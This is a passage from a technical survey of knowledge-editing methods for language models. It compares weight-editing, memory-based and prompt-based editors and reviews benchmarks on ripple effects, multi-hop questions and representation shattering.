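MEND and similar editors train a second neural network, called a hypernetwork, to produce the weight change instead of calculating it from a formula, as ROME and its successors do. The hypernetwork takes the gradient, which is the change that one step of ordinary fine-tuning would make to a weight matrix, and turns it into a better change. For a single token, the gradient is the product of two vectors, so the hypernetwork can work on those vectors instead of the millions of entries in the full matrix. Training rewards the hypernetwork when an edit produces the new answer and penalizes it when predictions for unrelated inputs shift.

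The training takes time, but each edit is then quick. MEND made its 10,000 edits to GPT-J in 98 seconds, though they had almost no effect. Recent editors of this kind work much better for large numbers of edits. *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses one hypernetwork to choose which layers to change for each fact and another to compute the change. After 8,000 zsRE edits, made one at a time, Llama 3 got 82.1% of the edited statements right. An older editor, RLEdit, scored 81.4%, so the choice of layers made little difference to reliability. It mattered more for locality, which was 48.4% with the learned choice and 30.3% when the layers were picked at random for a trained RLEdit.

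The same study shows that an editor's rank on CounterFact can depend on whether the test requires the model to produce the new answer or only to give it a higher probability than the old one. On the usual measure, which only compares the two answers, AlphaEdit beat HiEdit on the edited statements by 73.1% to 66.5%. When Wang and colleagues required every token of the new answer to be the model's top prediction, HiEdit scored 31.7% and AlphaEdit 11.6%.

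### Leaving the weights alone

Other methods avoid interference by storing edits outside the original weights. *HoReN* (2026) describes two of them. GRACE keeps a table of internal vectors, each with a replacement. When the model's vector at a chosen layer is close enough to an entry, GRACE swaps in the replacement; otherwise the model runs as before. WISE copies one MLP and writes all edits into the copy. Both methods preserve the model's original answers as long as the system uses the stored edits only when they apply.

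The weak point is deciding whether a question matches a stored edit. If the system requires a very close match, a reworded question misses the edit. When Jung and colleagues tested GRACE on zsRE, it had perfect locality but got only 27.1% of reworded questions right, against 27.0% for the unedited model. They were testing a rival to their own method, and a looser match might have done better, with some loss of locality. *DOW-KE* (2026) also notes that the memory takes more space to store and more computation to search as the number of edits grows.

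Jung and colleagues' method, LightEdit, stores each edit as a sentence. When a question arrives, LightEdit searches for the most similar edits, and a small classifier predicts whether any of them is relevant. If none is, the original model answers without them. Otherwise LightEdit adds the relevant edits to the prompt and lowers the probability of the old answer's first token, in case the model still relies on its weights. On CounterFact it scored 99.7% for reliability, 81.4% for generality and 97.8% for locality. *EngramEdit* (2026) uses a different kind of memory, whose entries respond to several wordings of the same fact, and reports that new facts remained accessible through 5,000 edits.

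The simplest approach is to state the new fact in the prompt. This works even on commercial models whose weights are secret, but a model may repeat the new fact without using it in its reasoning. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, train a model once to reason step by step from facts in its prompt. New edits then need no further training, because the system adds each fact to a searchable store and retrieves it when a question resembles it. With 20,000 to 30,000 edits in the store, the system scored 89% on rephrased questions and 93% on similar subjects.

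These scores are better than most that weight changes achieve at that scale. A stored sentence is probably the sensible choice for a company that wants its chatbot to give the name of its new chief executive. But the error remains in the model's weights, and the correction helps only when the search finds it. For instance, a stored sentence about doxycycline and sunburn may not turn up when a traveller who takes the drug asks for a packing list. A fact in the weights needs no search, so it could in principle influence that answer, although edited facts often fail to carry over to related questions.

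## Whether an edited fact behaves like knowledge

In 2023 the footballer Lionel Messi left Paris Saint-Germain for Inter Miami. If someone edits a model to give Inter Miami as his club, the model should also place him in an American league and give the United States as his country of residence, but it should not change his birthplace or his mother's name. The usual tests of an edit check hardly any of this, because they cover only the edited statement, rewordings of it and facts about other subjects.

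Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, use Messi's transfer to introduce ripple effects, the other changes that an edit implies. Most editors that rewrite weights handle these badly, so editing often changes a model's answer to one question without giving it a fact it can use elsewhere.

### Related facts

Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits, a benchmark of 4,000 edits. Half insert real facts that had recently entered Wikidata, and the rest insert false ones about random or popular subjects. One edit adds Nicholas Carminowe as a sibling of the musician Prince. The table shows four of the six tests, with average scores for ROME on GPT-2 XL.

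| What the test checks | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Carminowe's siblings now include Prince | 26.5% |
| Facts about the new object | The profession of Prince's sibling can be Carminowe's | 37.9% |
| Facts that lead to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe | 37.7% |
| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother stays the same | 37.6% |

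One of the other two tests checks whether the edit also applies to "Prince Roger Nelson", and models passed it at least 87% of the time. The other checks whether the model still treats Tyka Nelson, Prince's real sister, as his sibling.

The last row of the table is the most worrying. Cohen and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, so ROME made the model lose about six in ten correct answers that should not have changed. ROME's key depends only on the subject, so an edit to one fact can damage other facts about the same subject. Locality tests miss this damage because they ask about other subjects.

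ROME, MEMIT and MEND had average accuracies between 38% and 66% across the models tested. Questions about the logical consequences of an edit were harder when the subject was popular. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the model answered 53.8% of these questions correctly for random subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because popular subjects have more connected facts to update. Moving Rome to France, for instance, would also change the country of the Colosseum and many other facts.

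The researchers also left the weights unchanged and put the new fact before the question, in a sentence that began "Imagine that". This beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA. The models could evidently work out many of the consequences when the fact was in the prompt, so weak reasoning can't fully explain why weight edits failed.

### Chains of facts

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests edited models on questions that depend on two to four linked facts. After an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, a model should give a new answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" Other edits are deliberately absurd, such as making James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and moving the University of Glasgow to Beijing. A model given both edits should combine them and answer that the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters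 in Beijing.

The test included only chains in which GPT-J could recall every unedited fact. Before editing, the model answered 40.5% of the chained questions correctly. This fell to 7.4% after ROME edits and 7.0% after MEMIT edits, although the model could state 88% and 96% of the edited facts, respectively, when asked directly. The scoring was generous, since a question counted as correct if the model answered any one of three wordings correctly.

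Letting the model write out its steps raised ROME's score to 19.9%, possibly because the edit takes effect at the subject's name. If the edited fact is about Rishi Sunak's wife, a question about "the British Prime Minister" doesn't contain his name, but the name appears once the model writes it in its steps. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) builds its tests around this distinction, separating questions in which the edited fact is the first step from those in which it is the second.

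Most editing methods did no better on real changes. On a set of updates that had taken place between 2021 and 2023, ROME and MEMIT inserted every fact, but GPT-J then answered only 0.3% of the chained questions correctly without writing out its steps. After edits with MEND, it answered 16.0% correctly, or 38.2% when it wrote out its steps. Zhong and colleagues suspect that MEND is particularly good at editing certain relations, such as who is head of state.

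### Natural questions and free answers

These results don't show whether editing at least corrects the answer to the question itself. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Mirage of Model Editing* with QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three existing tests, including SimpleQA. They took questions that models had got wrong, edited in the right answers one fact at a time, and then asked the questions again in the ordinary way. Six editing methods corrected an average of 38.5% of Llama 2's errors, compared with average scores of around 96% under the usual editing tests.

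Results varied widely around the average. Fine-tuning corrected 61.1% of the errors and ROME 58.5%, while GRACE, which keeps its edits in a separate table, corrected 1.2%. Harder questions explain little of the fall, because scores also dropped sharply when Yang and colleagues applied their testing method to zsRE and CounterFact.

Much of the difference came from help that the older tests gave the model. One QAEdit question asks whom the photographer Grete Stern married (Horacio Coppola). Suppose an edited model starts its answer with "Walter". In teacher forcing, the tester ignores this, supplies "Horacio" and checks whether the model continues with "Coppola". If it does, it gets credit for half of the answer. The tester also cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one, so anything the model would have written afterwards isn't scored.

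Yang and colleagues removed these advantages in controlled tests on Llama 3 8B. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Change to the test | Fine-tuning | ROME | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100% | 98.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| A task instruction precedes the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| The model continues from its own words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
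| A language model judges the answer as right or wrong | 75.1% | 78.3% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| The answer ends where the model stops | 52.8% | 55.6% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

Putting an instruction before the question is enough to break the close match that GRACE depends on. The last step lowers every other editor's score more than any earlier step does. Some models gave the right answer and then kept repeating it or added something false. A user would object to both, but an answer that starts correctly and then rambles is different from a failure to learn the fact. ROME's 55.6% therefore probably understates how often the new fact reached the weights, but its 98.5% is still far higher than how often a user would get a good answer.

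### A thousand edits in a row

A company that maintains a chatbot would have to make corrections continually. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit corrections one after another, the average success rate across editors and models fell to about 9%. ROME and MEMIT scored close to zero. New edits overwrote earlier ones, and each further edit was less likely to work. In a shorter trial with MEMIT, the first batch of 20 corrections mostly succeeded, but a few more batches undid much of that success.

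MEMIT did better with larger batches of edits, and best with all of them at once, but no method reached 30% after 1,000 edits.

Fine-tuning scored highest, with an average of 40.5%, but the fine-tuned models now failed most of the unrelated questions, with a locality score of 0.4% on Llama 3. GRACE had perfect locality, but only about 2% of its corrections were in place. Yang and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit or the other recent editors designed for long sequences, so the collapse may not apply to them. However, AlphaEdit's scores also depend heavily on how strict the test is.

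### Consequences by rule

Writing tests for ripple effects by hand takes a lot of work. Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) automated it in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*. Their program searches a knowledge base for regularities, which a language model turns into questions. One regularity is that spouses tend to share a citizenship, so after an edit that changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship to Australian, the edited model should also give her husband's citizenship as Australian.

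The largest gap was for a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, which scored 24.6 out of 100 for word overlap on the edited facts and 0.45 on their supposed consequences. But these numbers are hard to interpret, because all of the models were versions of GPT-2 and most edits had barely worked. ROME's answers matched the edited fact exactly in fewer than 8% of cases. An editor called Knowledge Neurons did better on the consequences (14.3) than on the edits (1.3). Moteu Ngoli and colleagues take this as a sign that the method generalizes well. Their sample questions, such as what Carl Sagan's occupation was, suggest instead that the editor had hardly changed the model, which could still answer questions that didn't depend on an edit.

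The rules also have exceptions. When a woman becomes Australian, her husband's nationality doesn't change, so a model that left it unchanged would be right but would lose points. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to make edits rather than test them, applying each change to related facts. It has the same problem, because a rule that usually holds will sometimes spread an error.

### Where tracing points and where edits work

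ROME edits a middle layer because causal tracing found strong effects there on average. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this reasoning works for individual facts. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, an edit to that fact should work best in the layers where tracing finds the strongest effects.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at nine different layers. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

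The result also held for paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, where an edit has more room to fail, and for other editors, a second model and a second dataset. These checks matter because ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time in every layer except the last, which left tracing little to predict. Hase and colleagues then changed the task to make it more like tracing. In the closest version, they trained the model to give the right answer even when noise had damaged the subject's name. Tracing helped here, but it explained only about 3% more of the variation in edit success.

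This refutes the idea that engineers should trace a fact to decide which layer to edit. It also weakens the common argument that a successful edit confirms where the model stored the fact. It doesn't refute the tracing results themselves. Hase and colleagues still say tracing revealed the role of the MLPs at the subject's last token, and ROME works better there than at other tokens.

Hase and colleagues explain the apparent contradiction by saying that the two methods serve different purposes. Tracing finds where information about a fact travels during a prediction, while editing requires the best place to interfere with it. Every layer adds to a running total, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what several others contribute. They hypothesize: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Hochman and colleagues later found backup paths for most facts, which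 fits this hypothesis well.

If an edit overrides a fact instead of replacing it, the old fact may still be in the weights. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found that the original answer could often still be recovered after an edit, across three models and five editing methods. Editing is therefore a poor way to delete information such as a person's private details, even if the edit passes every test of reliability.

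### Representation shattering

Changing one fact in a model can damage others. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes these unwanted changes to closeness in the model's internal space, which can differ from what people consider related. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied the problem in a two-layer transformer, which was small enough to inspect. They invented 2,048 entities and arranged them in three different rings. Each fact identifies the entity that lies one to four steps away from another, in either direction. The trained model recalled these facts almost perfectly and could also infer facts it had never seen. When the researchers plotted its internal vectors, the entities formed a ring.

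An edit that moves one entity's neighbour breaks this arrangement. If B follows A, and an edit puts C after A instead, then the facts about what lies two or three steps away no longer agree. Nishi and colleagues measured the distortion by comparing the distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit:

$$R = \frac{\lVert D_*-D_\varnothing\rVert_F}{\lVert D_\varnothing\rVert_F}$$

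Here $D_\varnothing$ holds the distances in the original model and $D_*$ those in the edited one. The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. $R$ is zero if no distance has changed.

With ROME, a false edit that moved the answer by one step lowered accuracy by about 2 points, and $R$ was about 1.8. A two-step move lowered accuracy by about 67 points, with $R$ at about 22, and a four-step move lowered it by about 75 points, with $R$ at about 28. Nishi and colleagues call this representation shattering.

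Edits that corrected the model's few mistakes also lowered accuracy, by about 22 points on average, even though the right answers fitted the ring. So the loss can't be due only to false edits, which no ring can accommodate. Across the corrective edits, the distortion explained about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy. This doesn't prove that distortion causes the loss, but it is consistent with the explanation that many facts share the same directions in a model's internal space, so a local change to the weights affects all of them.

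A single edit does far less harm in large models, and Yang and colleagues saw only minor side effects. But Nishi and colleagues found a milder version of shattering in Llama 3 8B, whose vectors for the months also form a ring. They used MEMIT to make 36 false edits about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another. The further the edits moved the answers, the more the ring broke up and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test.

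### The case for editing

In fairness to editing, many of the tests use absurd facts, such as that Japan's official language is Swedish, which should be hard to instill in a model. Despite their results, Yang and colleagues consider efficient changes to the weights worth pursuing.

Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) tested this defence in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*. They created realistic updates, such as a new chief executive at McDonald's, and invented the people involved so the model could not already know about them. The table shows results for Qwen3-32B when it answered without reasoning first.

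| Method | States the new fact | Answers multi-step questions | Answers questions that need two or three new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 90.3% | 3.0% | 13.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.5% | 4.3% | 15.6% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 100% | 86.5% | 36.5% |
| Gao and colleagues' method | about 100% | 93.8% | 71.9% |

ROME and AlphaEdit still performed poorly when the edited facts were realistic. Reasoning made the results worse. When Qwen3 reasoned before answering, ROME's success rate on the edited fact itself fell from 90.3% to 5.3%. This is a serious problem for such editors because today's leading models reason by default on many questions. Plain fine-tuning did surprisingly well, which suggests that much of the problem comes from ROME and similar methods rather than from storing new facts in weights.

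Gao and colleagues' own method trains the model to use a new fact as well as state it. For each update, a language model writes a short, news-style background story. The original model then writes questions that require the new fact as an intermediate step, such as "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?", and answers them with the story in its prompt. A copy of the model is trained to give the same answers, mostly without seeing the story, so it has to store the information in its weights. With reasoning switched on, the trained copy correctly answered 99% of the questions that combined several new facts, compared with 37.5% for plain fine-tuning.

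Absurd facts remained difficult. On the false edits from MQuAKE, the method scored 89.0% without reasoning but 43.6% with it. In one case the model produced the new fact, that Harry Kendall Thaw had married Vishal Bhardwaj, then labeled it fictional and reverted to what it had learned in pretraining. Training on full reasoning traces instead of final answers raised the score with reasoning to 83.0%, but it worsened results on the realistic updates, where the copy sometimes repeated irrelevant steps from the traces.

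The method is less convenient than ROME because it needs a story, a set of questions and a training run. Gao and colleagues also found that the model sometimes applied a new fact where it didn't belong. Still, the model lost only a little of its earlier updates over five rounds of training, and its score on a general knowledge test did not fall.

Other work tries to improve the direct edit. Guo and colleagues developed an editor for diffusion language models that fits one new value to many versions of a statement, each with different words hidden, including versions that start from the object. In Dream-7B, this raised accuracy on reversed questions from 20.3% to 83.6%, while existing editors for left-to-right models gained less than three points. On QAEdit, 44.6% of previously wrong answers became at least partly right. This is progress on the reversal curse, but it depends on a model that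 can read a sentence in both directions.

### Keeping a deployed model current

A developer who needs a model to answer questions about this month's events can edit its weights, train it further or have it retrieve the facts. Baser and colleagues note that retraining from scratch gives the strongest guarantee, but it is too expensive to do for every change.

Zhong and colleagues compared weight edits with a system called MeLLo, which keeps the new facts in a searchable list. MeLLo has the model split a question into steps and draft an answer to each. It then finds the closest fact in the list and asks the model whether that fact contradicts the draft. With GPT-J and the edits for one question at a time, MeLLo correctly answered 38.9% of MQuAKE's false-edit questions, compared with 11.8% for MEMIT. With the edits for 3,000 questions at once, MeLLo's score fell to 14.2%, because its search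 had many more chances to return the wrong fact, and MEMIT's fell to 5.4%. With real updates and the stronger GPT-3.5, MeLLo's score fell only from 91.1% to 85.5% when the list held all 1,868 sets of edits.

Retrieval also makes a mistaken edit easy to undo, since deleting a line from a list restores the old answer, though it requires extra computation on every question. Further training takes more computation at the start and is harder to reverse, but it doesn't depend on a search finding the fact.

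No study here runs all three approaches on the same facts, with the same model and the same budget, so we can't tell from these results which is best. Retrieval seems to suit facts that change often or that users ask about directly. Training in the style of Gao and colleagues seems to suit a smaller number of changes that should affect many other answers, such as a merger or a new law. It is hard to see a use for ROME-style edits in a deployed chatbot, but researchers can still use them to study what a small change to the weights does.

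### Whether the triple is the right unit

Most of these editors treat a fact as a triple that they can replace without changing any others. Messi's transfer doesn't fit this well, because it changed his club, league and home, which are separate triples. The triple (Messi, plays for, Inter Miami) also leaves out the date, so a model can't learn from it that "Paris Saint-Germain" is still the right answer for 2022.

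When an edit is false, the right consequences may be unclear. Nishi and colleagues ask what should follow from an edit that makes Reggie Miller, instead of Michael Jordan, the most valuable player in American basketball in 1998. Miller might have played for Jordan's team, the Chicago Bulls, or the Bulls might have had a bad year. The edited triple is compatible with both, so a benchmark that marks one of them wrong is testing its author's preference. Cohen and colleagues avoid the worst cases by testing only facts within two steps of the edit, and admit that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

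Gao and colleagues found that every method they compared did worse with bare facts than with background stories. The model that was supposed to teach the new fact sometimes used it only as an assumption for one question. Guo and colleagues found that different questions about one fact reach the early MLPs as different internal states, so an edit fitted to a single sentence covers only part of what the model uses.

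Triples are still useful for testing because they are easy to count and provide questions with definite answers. But a language model seems to hold a fact as many partial links to other things it has learned, rather than as the single complete entry a database can store. An edit that changes one of those links can pass a test written as a triple and leave the others unchanged.
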